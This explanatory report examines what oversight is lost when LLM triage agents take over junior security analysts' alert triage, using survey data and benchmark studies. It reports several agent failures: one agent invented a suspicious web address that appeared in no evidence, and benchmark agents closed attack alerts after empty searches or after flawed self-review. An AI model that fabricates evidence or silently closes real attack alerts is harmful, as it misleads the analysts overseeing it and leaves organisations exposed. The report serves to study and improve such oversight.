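# Oversight gaps when AI agents replace junior security analysts

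## What junior security analysts do, and what an agent takes over

A security operations centre (SOC) is the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Detection tools send the team an alert when recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts have harmless causes, so someone has to look at each one and either close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. This first decision is called triage, and junior analysts have traditionally made it. They now share the work with triage agents, which are programs built on large language models that gather evidence on an alert and give or carry out a verdict. By June 2026, Google Cloud's agent alone had investigated more than 5 million alerts by the company's own count, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

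SOCs usually sort their staff into tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an arrangement in which tier 1 analysts, often juniors, triage alerts. Tier 2 investigates what they escalate, and tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that alerts have not yet flagged. Many teams are too small to divide the work this neatly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical SOC at two to ten people.

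### One alert, from rule to verdict

When an employee's account signs in from Lisbon and, forty minutes later, from Singapore, software does a good deal of sorting before any person sees an alert. According to Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, a detection rule called Impossible Travel fires when the same user is active in two places within less time than the journey would take. The rule spends seven days learning a user's habits before it alerts on new locations, and it ignores a pair of locations if the company has marked both addresses as safe. A Microsoft product post describes further filters. Visits from addresses that belong to a known VPN (a service that masks a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere) do not count. The software then labels each remaining visit normal or suspicious, and it raises an alert only if at least one looks suspicious.

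The alert then reaches the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and alerts and lets analysts search them. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the SIEM converts records from firewalls, servers and antivirus tools into one format, links related events, and ranks the results for the analysts' queue.

A tier 1 analyst picks it up there. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, who placed researchers in a university SOC as entry-level analysts, break the job into five tasks: claim the alert, read its details, look up context, write down the findings, and close or escalate. For the Singapore sign-in, Microsoft's guide supplies most of the lookups:

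- Does the address belong to a VPN that the company has approved but not yet registered with the tool? If so, the analyst dismisses the alert and registers the address range.
- Did the employee really travel? A phone in airplane mode can still appear connected to the office mail server during the flight, then connect from the new country on landing.
- Do the device, operating system and browser match the ones the employee normally uses?
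- What else has the account done? A bulk download from the new location is a strong sign of a break-in, and a new rule forwarding the user's mail elsewhere is another warning.
- Does the employee's manager know of a trip?

If the location still seems implausible, Microsoft recommends suspending the user and resetting the password. Some SOCs are not allowed to do this themselves. An analyst at an outsourced security service told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could only monitor and notify the customer.

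Junior analysts spend little of their time on judgment. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent fourteen months in a university SOC and report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that much of a shift went on copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting for results. Each lookup depended on the one before, as analysts traced an outside address to an internal machine, the machine to a registered device, and the device to a person.

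Suppose the employee turns out to be working through a hotel's VPN. The account really was active from two distant addresses, but nothing is wrong. SOC staff call this a benign trigger, meaning that a rule fired correctly on legitimate activity. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs and concluded that most false positives are benign triggers. One analyst told them that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. In one example, a shop's furniture sales set off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The SOC could not switch the rule off because it also catches real attacks. Analysts can rewrite a faulty rule, but a benign trigger will keep coming back, and only someone who knows that the shop sells tables can close this one quickly.

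Usage of "false positive" is loose. Vendors and analysts often apply it to any alert with a harmless cause. In judging triage it helps to be stricter: a false positive is harmless activity that the analyst or agent takes for an attack. The opposite error is a false negative, or missed attack alert, where a real attack caused the alert and the analyst or agent gave a benign verdict, that is, judged it harmless and fit to close. (Attacks that set off no rule at all are a separate problem, and triage cannot fix it.)

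If real attacks caused 10 of 1,000 alerts, the base rate is 1%. Suppose an analyst escalates 20 of those alerts, and 8 of the 20 are real attacks. Recall, the share of attack alerts correctly recognised, is 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, is 40%. An analyst who closed all 1,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack.

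### Three jobs in one post

Filtering alerts is the visible part of tier 1 work. A long stream of mostly harmless alerts makes analysts slower and less careful, an effect known as alert fatigue. If tier 1 analysts did nothing else, the case for handing their work to an agent would depend only on speed and error rates.

Junior analysts also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. One analyst in Alahmadi and colleagues' study saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who knew nothing about it. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. The effort was wasted, as the study says, but an intruder's tool could have produced similar traffic. Another SOC routinely asks customers why a server has gone quiet, and some customers learn only then that something on their network has changed. Analysts also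 review and retune noisy rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) treats this tuning as continuous work for skilled staff, and warns that people without in-depth knowledge of the network may miss subtler signs of attack.

It is hard to say how useful this noticing is. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that human analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss, and one disagreed. But these practitioners were rating their own usefulness, and the survey did not count the anomalies that analysts actually caught.

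There is better evidence that the knowledge involved is hard to write down. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts real alarms from their own SOC. The analysts' verdicts were right in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Lucky guesses between two answers may account for some of that gap. Even so, an organisation cannot simply paste its analysts' stated reasons into an agent's instructions. What analysts need to know also changes. *REFINE* (2026), from researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, attributes the weakness of fixed prompts and rules to constant change in which systems matter, what the business is doing and how much risk analysts will accept.

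Tier 1 is also where future senior analysts learn the job, so an agent that takes over the routine cases removes the ones they would practice on. The university SOC that Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, each staying one to two years and working 10 to 20 hours a week on live alerts.

### How a triage agent works

A triage agent runs the analyst's chain of lookups in a loop. The language model reads the alert, chooses a query, and uses the result to choose the next one. When it has enough information, or reaches a limit, it writes a verdict with reasons.

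Banstola and colleagues publish one complete run from their first version. It began with an alert that a campus machine had contacted an outside server, with traffic matching the signature of a known backdoor. The agent found the connection in the network logs, then queried VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its IP address. The agent got the campus machine's internal address from a second log system, matched it to a device using address assignment records, and found the device's owner in the university directory. In its final report, it judged the machine likely compromised and recommended isolating it. It also called the domain a "confirmed" control server, but cited the 17 detections in the same sentence, so a reader could compare the claim with the evidence.

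Commercial agents work in much the same way, though some stop early on certain alerts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that first reads the alert's details and stops there if it rates the risk as low, so low-risk alerts get little investigation beyond that reading. For other alerts, it consults threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and runs further searches where it finds gaps. It produces a verdict with a confidence level after 60 seconds on average.

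SOCs used automation long before AI agents. Their playbooks began as written procedures for staff, but software can also run them as a fixed series of steps. For the Singapore sign-in, a playbook might compare the address with a list of company VPNs, close the alert on a match, and otherwise message the employee's manager. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* acknowledges that this hard-coded logic offers control, but says it can struggle with new situations, failed steps and missing information. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), older systems process the evidence their designers arranged for them to receive, while an agent can choose to fetch other evidence. This makes agents less predictable, because an engineer can read a playbook to learn which alerts it will close but has to run an agent to find out.

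### Four degrees of delegation

An organisation can hand over more or less of a junior analyst's work to an agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, separates systems that run on their own from those that support a human decision, and concludes that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for security-critical decisions. Two categories are too coarse for working out who could still catch a mistake, so four degrees of handover are more useful.

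**The agent gathers evidence and a person decides.** The later version of the university agent, which its makers call the Companion, could search and read but could not close a ticket or change any system. Analysts could catch errors while reading the evidence, questioning the agent, and settling on a verdict. The analyst filed the same verdict as the Companion on 72 of 108 tickets. In 15 of the others, the Companion was unsure about a kind of encrypted tunnel that looks odd in isolation, and the analysts closed the alerts because they knew that students often set up such tunnels, a fact that was in no database the agent could query. In another case, Banstola and colleagues report, the Companion made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst caught the error only by asking where the address had come from. These were experienced analysts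 who had chosen to use the tool, so newcomers might have caught less.

**The agent recommends and a person confirms.** The Companion was already close to this, since its drafts contained a verdict. A person still sees every alert before it closes, but sees the agent's verdict first. If the agent writes "harmless, hotel VPN" beside the Singapore sign-in, an analyst who spoke to the employee in the Lisbon office that morning will object, but one who reads only the verdict will not. The danger in this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict with less checking than the evidence calls for. One way to counter it is blind review, where the reviewer does not see the agent's verdict.

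**The agent closes the alerts it judges harmless and leaves the rest to people.** This report calls the arrangement resolve-benign, and vendors already sell it. Microsoft documents an agent that resolves the alerts it marks as false positives and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. The agent is generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. Google Cloud's guide sketches a more cautious version, in which a playbook closes alerts that the agent rates as false positives with high confidence and sends doubtful ones to a person.

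If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst will open it and see the mistake, but if it closes an alert about a real attack, the alert leaves the queue and, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may receive no further review. Microsoft's agent records its reasons and steps, and an analyst can change the classification, but someone has to open the closed alert first. Otherwise, the SOC will find the attack only through a later alert from the same intrusion, a user complaint, or a deliberate check. One such check is the planted test case, a simulated attack or known attack alert that the SOC puts into the live queue to see whether it is caught.

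**The agent can also act on accounts.** Dropzone AI, which sells a triage agent, says its product can revoke a user's sessions, force a new password or suspend the account, if the customer allows it. People tend to notice when such an action is wrong, because an employee who cannot log in will call the help desk, but by then the disruption has happened. Many SOCs therefore let agents handle triage but have people approve containment when the severity is high, a pattern VentureBeat calls "bounded autonomy". That approval protects the employee in Singapore from losing her account by mistake, but it doesn't help her if the sign-in was a thief's and the agent has already closed the alert, because then there is no containment to approve.

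## How many attacks the human tier already misses

A triage agent that misses some attacks may still be an improvement if the analysts it replaces missed more. Analysts miss attacks either because they misjudge an alert they open or because they don't have time to open every alert.

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week, 20 of them caused by attacks. Its analysts have time to examine only the 2,000 that the SIEM ranks as most severe, which include 15 of the 20 attack alerts. If they recognise 80% of the attack alerts they open, they find 12 and miss 8. They close three of those eight as harmless and never open the other five.

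An analyst in this SOC has a recall of 80% on the alerts she reads, but the team's recall on the whole queue is only 60%. The sum is a simple product:

attack alerts found = attack alerts in the queue × share opened × share recognised = 20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 12

All three inputs are hard to measure in a real SOC, and the published evidence on them varies a lot in quality.

### Alerts that nobody opens

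Articles about AI in the SOC keep repeating three figures: the average enterprise SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, even a fully staffed team can handle only 22% of them, and more than 60% of teams admit to ignoring alerts that later proved critical. VentureBeat and Techverda's *AI in the SOC* (2026) print all three in almost the same words, and neither names a source.

The first two figures do not fit a typical SOC. VentureBeat puts a proper investigation at 20 to 40 minutes. Even at 20 minutes each, investigating 22% of 10,000 alerts a day would take more than 730 hours, or about 92 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Most SOCs have two to ten people.

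The 10,000 figure may come from a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Forrester Consulting ran in 2020. Palo Alto Networks' *Forrester Study* reports over 11,000 alerts a day for the average team. Security Magazine notes that the survey was commissioned, and Palo Alto Networks sells security tools. The investor Tunguz gives a range of 5,000 to 11,000 a day and links to a page of Google search results as the source.

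The 22% is harder to trace. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* gives 22% as the median share of alerts that organisations leave uninvestigated, which is nearly the reverse of Techverda's claim. The survey also came out in August 2026, months after Techverda published the figure.

The same survey found that 60% of respondents had ignored or never investigated an alert that later proved material, meaning it put customer data, systems or business at risk. Prophet, which sells AI for SOCs, questioned 250 people for the survey, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). This survey cannot be the origin of the 60% claim either, though Prophet's survey from the year before may be. Taken at face value, the responses mean that most teams remember at least one bad miss. They don't give a miss rate, because a team that ignored one important alert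 in a year counts the same as a team that ignored fifty, and nobody can report a miss that was never discovered.

Other surveys put the volume well below 10,000 a day:

- Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, on the 2025 survey, gives an average of 960 alerts a day, or 3,181 at companies with more than 20,000 employees. Respondents left about 40% uninvestigated.
- In the 2026 survey the uninvestigated share averaged 28%. Only a little over a quarter of organisations received more than 500 alerts a day, IT-Online reports.
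- The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners for the vendor Crogl. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports about 4,300 alerts a day, of which teams investigated 37%.
- In a 451 Research survey, teams could not investigate 45% of their daily alerts, according to Andesite's *Research survey reveals that SOC teams are unable to investigate 45%*.
- Staff whom IBM surveyed got to half the alerts they were supposed to review in a day.

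Across these surveys, the share of alerts that nobody opens ranges from 28% to 63%. Most of the companies publishing these figures sell a remedy, the respondents were estimating, and "investigated" can mean anything from a glance to an hour's work. Still, every survey found a large unopened share, which is plausible given how many analysts it would take to review every alert. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each one ten minutes.

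At ten minutes each, the 2,000 alerts in the running example would take eight full-time analysts about a week to review. The SOC in the example leaves 80% of its queue unopened, a larger share than any of the surveys found. The example represents an overloaded team, and a team that already opens most of its alerts has less to gain from an agent.

### How few alerts come from attacks

The best measurement of a real alert queue comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, whose nine-person SOC watches thousands of servers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the SOC's own forensic reports on successful attacks.

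From December 2020 the SOC blocked some offending addresses automatically, which dealt with 45% of the alerts but still left about 13,800 a day. Of all 14.4 million alerts in this later period, at least 49% were benign triggers and 27% came from failed attacks. The researchers could not explain another 24%. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01%.

Even that figure needs careful interpretation, because the 1,114 alerts came from only three intrusions, and one of them raised 1,101. That intrusion began in November 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password, without raising an alert. Two minutes later the attacker began using the server to scan other machines, which raised a flood of alerts from 03:44. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. The other two intrusions raised 12 alerts and one. The single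 alert concerned an insider mining cryptocurrency, and the SOC caught it among that day's 24,921 alerts. The SOC had written a rule for this behaviour after an earlier case.

A base rate per alert is therefore a poor guide to how many intrusions a team faces. At the NCSA's rate, the SOC in the running example would see about one attack alert a week instead of 20. Two practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey gave far higher estimates. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and the other found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. Their estimates cover only alerts that people had chosen to investigate, while the NCSA's rate comes from an open research network that strangers scan constantly. The example's 0.2% lies between these rates, but no study establishes it as typical.

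Triage could not have caught every attack at the NCSA. Eleven successful attacks occurred during the four years of alert data. The SOC learned of four of them through users or through other tools and contacts rather than network alerts, and three of those four triggered no network alert. The forensic reports can't be used to calculate the analysts' miss rate, because they cover only attacks that someone eventually found. Yang and colleagues say the unexplained 24% may include attacks that nobody found.

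Practitioners disagree about whether false positives are the main problem. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce them, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), who came from six industries, said false positives were not a major issue. Their most common complaint was poor visibility. 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers who discussed it said they could not see all the devices on the network or how they connected.

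Part of this disagreement comes from how people define "false positive." An analyst who calls the hotel VPN alert a benign trigger can spend all day on such alerts and still report few false positives. Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees also said they tuned noisy rules by hand, and one manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing real attacks. Both studies are small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so they can't establish how common either problem is.

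Handing the work to an agent won't necessarily resolve the complaint about visibility. If nobody has recorded which machine an address belongs to, the agent's lookup fails just as the analyst's does.

### Recognising a rare attack

The 80% recognition rate in the running example has limited support. Moosmann and colleagues gave their 12 analysts six cases from the SOC's records, two of which were real attacks. In one, an internal machine tried to contact a malware control server, and in the other, a security tool quarantined a malicious script. Nine analysts recognised the first attack and ten the second, so 19 of the 24 verdicts on these attacks were correct, or 79%. The control group in a Microsoft trial on phishing emails also had a recall of 0.79.

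If the 24 verdicts are treated as independent, they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 91%, but they are not really independent, since they concern just two attacks in one SOC. The conditions also differed from a normal shift. The analysts had about five minutes per case and could not consult each other, which probably lowered their accuracy. But they also knew that researchers were testing them, and a third of the cases were attacks, which may have raised it.

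That last condition probably made them look better than they are. People miss a rare target more often than a common one, even when it is equally easy to see, because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

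Sawyer and Hancock tested the effect on a security task in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, some with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer. Participants in the 1% group saw only three attacks each, and clerical email is not alert triage, so the effect may differ in size in a SOC, though its direction is probably the same. In the running example, 0.75% of the 2,000 alerts that the analysts open are attacks, far below the third that Moosmann and colleagues' analysts faced.

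Automation could help here. If an agent removed most of the harmless alerts and passed on 200, including 16 attack alerts, 8% of the alerts people read would be real. They might well recognise more of them, as long as the agent had not already closed the important ones.

Fatigue should lower recognition too, but most of the evidence is about how people feel. In a Trend Micro poll of 2,303 security decision makers, 51% felt that alert volume was overwhelming their team, and 70% said that the work affected them emotionally at home, according to Security Magazine's *70% of SOC teams overwhelmed by threat volume* (2021). Four years later, Splunk surveyed 2,058 security leaders, and 52% called their SOC overworked, according to Security Magazine's *52% of SOC Teams Are Overworked, New Report Shows* (2025). Both companies sell security software. The polls are decent evidence of strain, which is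 a reason to change the job even if it doesn't affect accuracy. But neither poll compared analysts' verdicts at the start and end of a shift, and Moosmann and colleagues' exercise lasted only half an hour, too short to make that comparison.

Incentives also affect what analysts report. Outsourced SOCs told Alahmadi and colleagues that their analysts send customers almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. This raises recall but wastes customers' time. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quickly marking alerts as benign. Any measured human baseline therefore partly reflects these incentives.

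### An alert that reached the right people

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the attack in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), relying largely on press accounts. They reported that Target's malware detection system raised urgent alerts when the intruders installed software to send out the card data, but the security team did not react.

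Target had bought that system for $1.6 million only months earlier. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suggest the staff there may have distrusted the new tool. Kokulu and colleagues say only that the reasons are unknown.

The first people to see the alert thus made the right decision. An agent with perfect recall in place of the Bangalore team would have sent Minneapolis the same alert, perhaps faster, and the result would have been the same unless its evidence had been more persuasive. The detection system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that many SOCs did the same because false alarms had made them distrust automatic action.

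Escalating an attack alert does not always stop the attack, so the 12 alerts that the analysts find and pass on in the running example should not all be counted as stopped attacks.

### What moves the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. Fractions are averages over many weeks.

| Change | Attack alerts opened | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
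| None | 15 of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Severity ranking no better than chance | 4 of 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Perfect severity ranking | 20 of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Time to examine 6,000 alerts, which contain 18 attack alerts | 18 of 20 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Analysts recognise 60% | 15 of 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Analysts recognise 90% | 15 of 20 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Twice as many attack alerts, ranked equally well | 30 of 40 | 24 | 16 |

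The severity ranking has the largest effect on how many attack alerts the analysts find. If it were no better than random, the top 2,000 alerts in the queue would hold only a fifth of the attack alerts, and the same analysts would find about three. Much of what looks like human performance therefore comes from the SIEM and whoever tuned it. Even analysts who recognised every attack alert they opened would still miss the five ranked below the top 2,000.

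If attack alerts doubled while staffing stayed the same, the team in the example would both find and miss twice as many. In practice, it would probably do worse, since more attacks usually bring more alerts of every kind.

A team that misses one alert may still catch the intrusion through another. If an intrusion raises three alerts and the team has an independent 60% chance of finding each, it will miss all three only about 6% of the time. The chances are rarely independent, though, because an analyst who has decided that a server's odd traffic is a backup job will close the next two alerts for the same reason. And when an intrusion raises only one alert, as the cryptocurrency mining at the NCSA did, the team has no other alert to catch it by.

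The agent should be compared with the team's 60%, not the analyst's 80%. An agent that investigated all 10,000 alerts and recognised 65% of the attack alerts would look worse than a junior analyst in a side-by-side test, but it would find 13 attacks to the team's 12. At 80% it would find 16. In a SOC that already opens every alert, however, an agent with 65% recall would catch three fewer attacks a week than the analysts did. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners interviewed at 17 organisations described a shift in concern from false positives to the attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models. Before the agent arrives, a manager can find out which case applies by measuring how much of the queue people open and planting test cases both near the top and far down.

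## How triage agents miss attacks in controlled tests

Accuracy is almost worthless as a measure of a triage agent, whether it comes from a laboratory test or a vendor's report on live use. Only 20 of the example SOC's 10,000 weekly alerts are attack alerts, so an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time. Recall, the share of attack alerts the agent finds, is the figure to ask for. An agent that reads every alert would match the overloaded team's 12 attack alerts with only 60% recall, and would find 18 with 90%.

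An agent that escalates every alert will miss no attacks, but it saves analysts no work. A useful test result therefore includes both the share of attack alerts the agent missed and the share of all alerts it sent to people.

### Missed alerts and missed intrusions

Recall per alert doesn't show how many intrusions an agent misses. If an agent misses 40% of attack alerts and each intrusion raises three alerts, it misses all three for 6.4% of intrusions when its errors are independent, as a human team would. When it always makes the same error on all three alerts, it misses 40% of intrusions.

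Real agents will fall somewhere in between, but they will probably repeat many of their mistakes. One model with one set of instructions reads every alert, so if it mistakes an intruder's remote-access tool for ordinary administration on Monday, it will probably do the same on another machine on Thursday. People repeat their errors too, but a different person takes over on the next shift. A test should group attack alerts by intrusion and count the intrusions in which the agent escalated no alerts.

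### Five designs on the same alerts

The most detailed public test of alert triage is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of logs from a public research dataset through a working SIEM. The logs cover an attack in which an intruder probes a company's servers and later gains higher privileges. They sampled 1,247 of the alerts that the SIEM raised, and the attack had caused 225 of them.

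An agent received one alert at a time and had to close or escalate it. It could search for related alerts, follow a user or address through the security records, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up machines. The correct answers stayed outside the system until scoring.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five used the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI has since released several more capable models.

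| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three queries, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five queries, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
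| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the paper's other totals.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It processed about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000. Majority voting did not help, because it improves on a single run only if that run is right more often than wrong, and ReAct recognised just 48% of the attack alerts.

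All five designs leaned towards closing. They sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of the alerts to analysts, although attacks had caused 18%.

All five designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas independent errors at these miss rates would have produced about nine such cases. Some alerts were evidently hard for GPT-4.1 however the work was organised. A SOC that ran all five designs and escalated whatever any of them flagged would have caught the other 199 attack alerts, cutting the miss rate to 11.6%, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts and paid five sets of model fees.

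All 225 attack alerts belonged to one campaign, and even the worst design escalated 67 of them, so no design missed the intrusion entirely. An analyst might still have overlooked it, because 223 of the alerts concerned scanning, in which an intruder probes servers for hidden directories, weak software or open services. Strangers scan internet-facing servers all the time, so an analyst may reasonably treat another scan as a failed attempt. The other two alerts came from the stage at which the intruder gained higher privileges.

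### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Tsegai and colleagues also analysed the step-by-step records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the errors.

The agents often took an empty search result as proof that an alert was a false alarm. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its queries returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing.

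A search can return nothing even when an attack took place, because the agent searched the wrong hour, because two log systems write a machine's name differently, or because nobody collects the relevant log. In the Singapore sign-in case, an agent that searches the wrong mail log for a new forwarding rule will find none, even if a thief created one.

Across the five designs, 1,148 closures followed investigations that retrieved no records. Of those closures, 211 (18.4%) were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing an alert without retrieving any records was no safer than closing one at random. This habit would be hard to notice in a real queue, because nearly all the alerts closed this way would be harmless.

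Further searching tended to make detection worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no query came back empty, but only 11.9% after two queries came back empty.

Self-review also did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned many correct escalations into closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved nothing new and was reinterpreting the same evidence. A vendor's assurance that an agent "checks its own work" is therefore no evidence of a lower miss rate.

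The agents did not investigate harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although wrongly closing an alert is the more serious mistake. The number of queries before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer useful results before closing an alert than before escalating one. The Chain-of-Verification design averaged 1.68 successful searches before closing an alert and 2.55 before escalating one.

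### A proposed verdict, a challenger and a judge

The same researchers built a sixth design, AIDA, to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests evidence, with up to five queries per round. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each query and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
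2. The Strategist commits itself to a proposed verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. The Adversary, a model working in a separate session, sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the verdict or that some specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge, also a language model, weighs the verdict and the objection against the records. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. To close, it needs a positive harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If an important gap remains, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

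In one published case, an employee's mail account logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist classified this as an automated attack and proposed escalating it. The Adversary pointed out that the records contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of the sample, made up of 218 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones. It made about twice as many queries before closing an alert as before escalating one, and it never closed an attack alert without retrieving at least one record. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so the example SOC would pay roughly $1,100 a week to have AIDA investigate its whole queue.

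If those error rates held there, AIDA would escalate about 19 of the week's 20 attack alerts and about 117 harmless ones. People would read fewer than 140 alerts instead of 2,000. Even if they recognised only 80% of the escalated attack alerts, they would find 15 or 16 instead of 12 and have most of the week left for other work.

The Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms, but they do not seem to have reduced the miss rate. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. When the researchers ran the Strategist alone on 300 of the alerts, it caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the full AIDA did, with less than a fifth of the tokens.

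Recall probably improved because of the Strategist's instructions, and the tidier record of evidence may also have helped. The Strategist is told that closing an alert is the riskier decision, that it should try different search terms when a search finds little, and that the text of the alert itself may be the only trace of a scan. This is encouraging for buyers because instructions are easy to change.

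### An easy sample

The alerts in AIDA's test seriously weaken its result. Two detection rules for failed requests to a web server raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and, in this sample, never fired on harmless activity. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms.

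The sample therefore provides little evidence on the hardest part of triage, telling an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule, as in the furniture shop's "drop table" alerts. This makes the five simpler designs' results worse, since they missed at least 40% of attacks that a script could have picked out. AIDA's 3.1% can't be used to estimate how it would perform on lookalikes. Three of its seven misses were attack alerts whose log lines were identical to harmless ones.

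The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have fitted them to this campaign. They then ran AIDA unchanged on a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. Attacks caused 20 of its 337 alerts, or about 6%, and AIDA missed one of them. For that alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once during a long sweep, found nothing but the original alert, and proposed closing the alert. The Adversary and the Judge had only the same thin evidence and agreed. One miss in 20 is a good sign, but it is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 24%.

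The choice of model matters as much as the design. AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score on the 300-alert subset when it used Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, but it missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts when it used Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. A test result applies only to the combination of model and instructions that produced it, so an agent has to be tested again if the vendor changes the model.

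### Better scores with the evidence supplied

Other tests have found far fewer misses under easier conditions. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SIABench, with 135 network alerts, 55 of them from attacks. The agent received each alert with a file of the surrounding network traffic and had to decide whether the alert was real. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 attack alerts and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 and raised seven false alarms. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 47 but mistook 34 harmless alerts for attacks.

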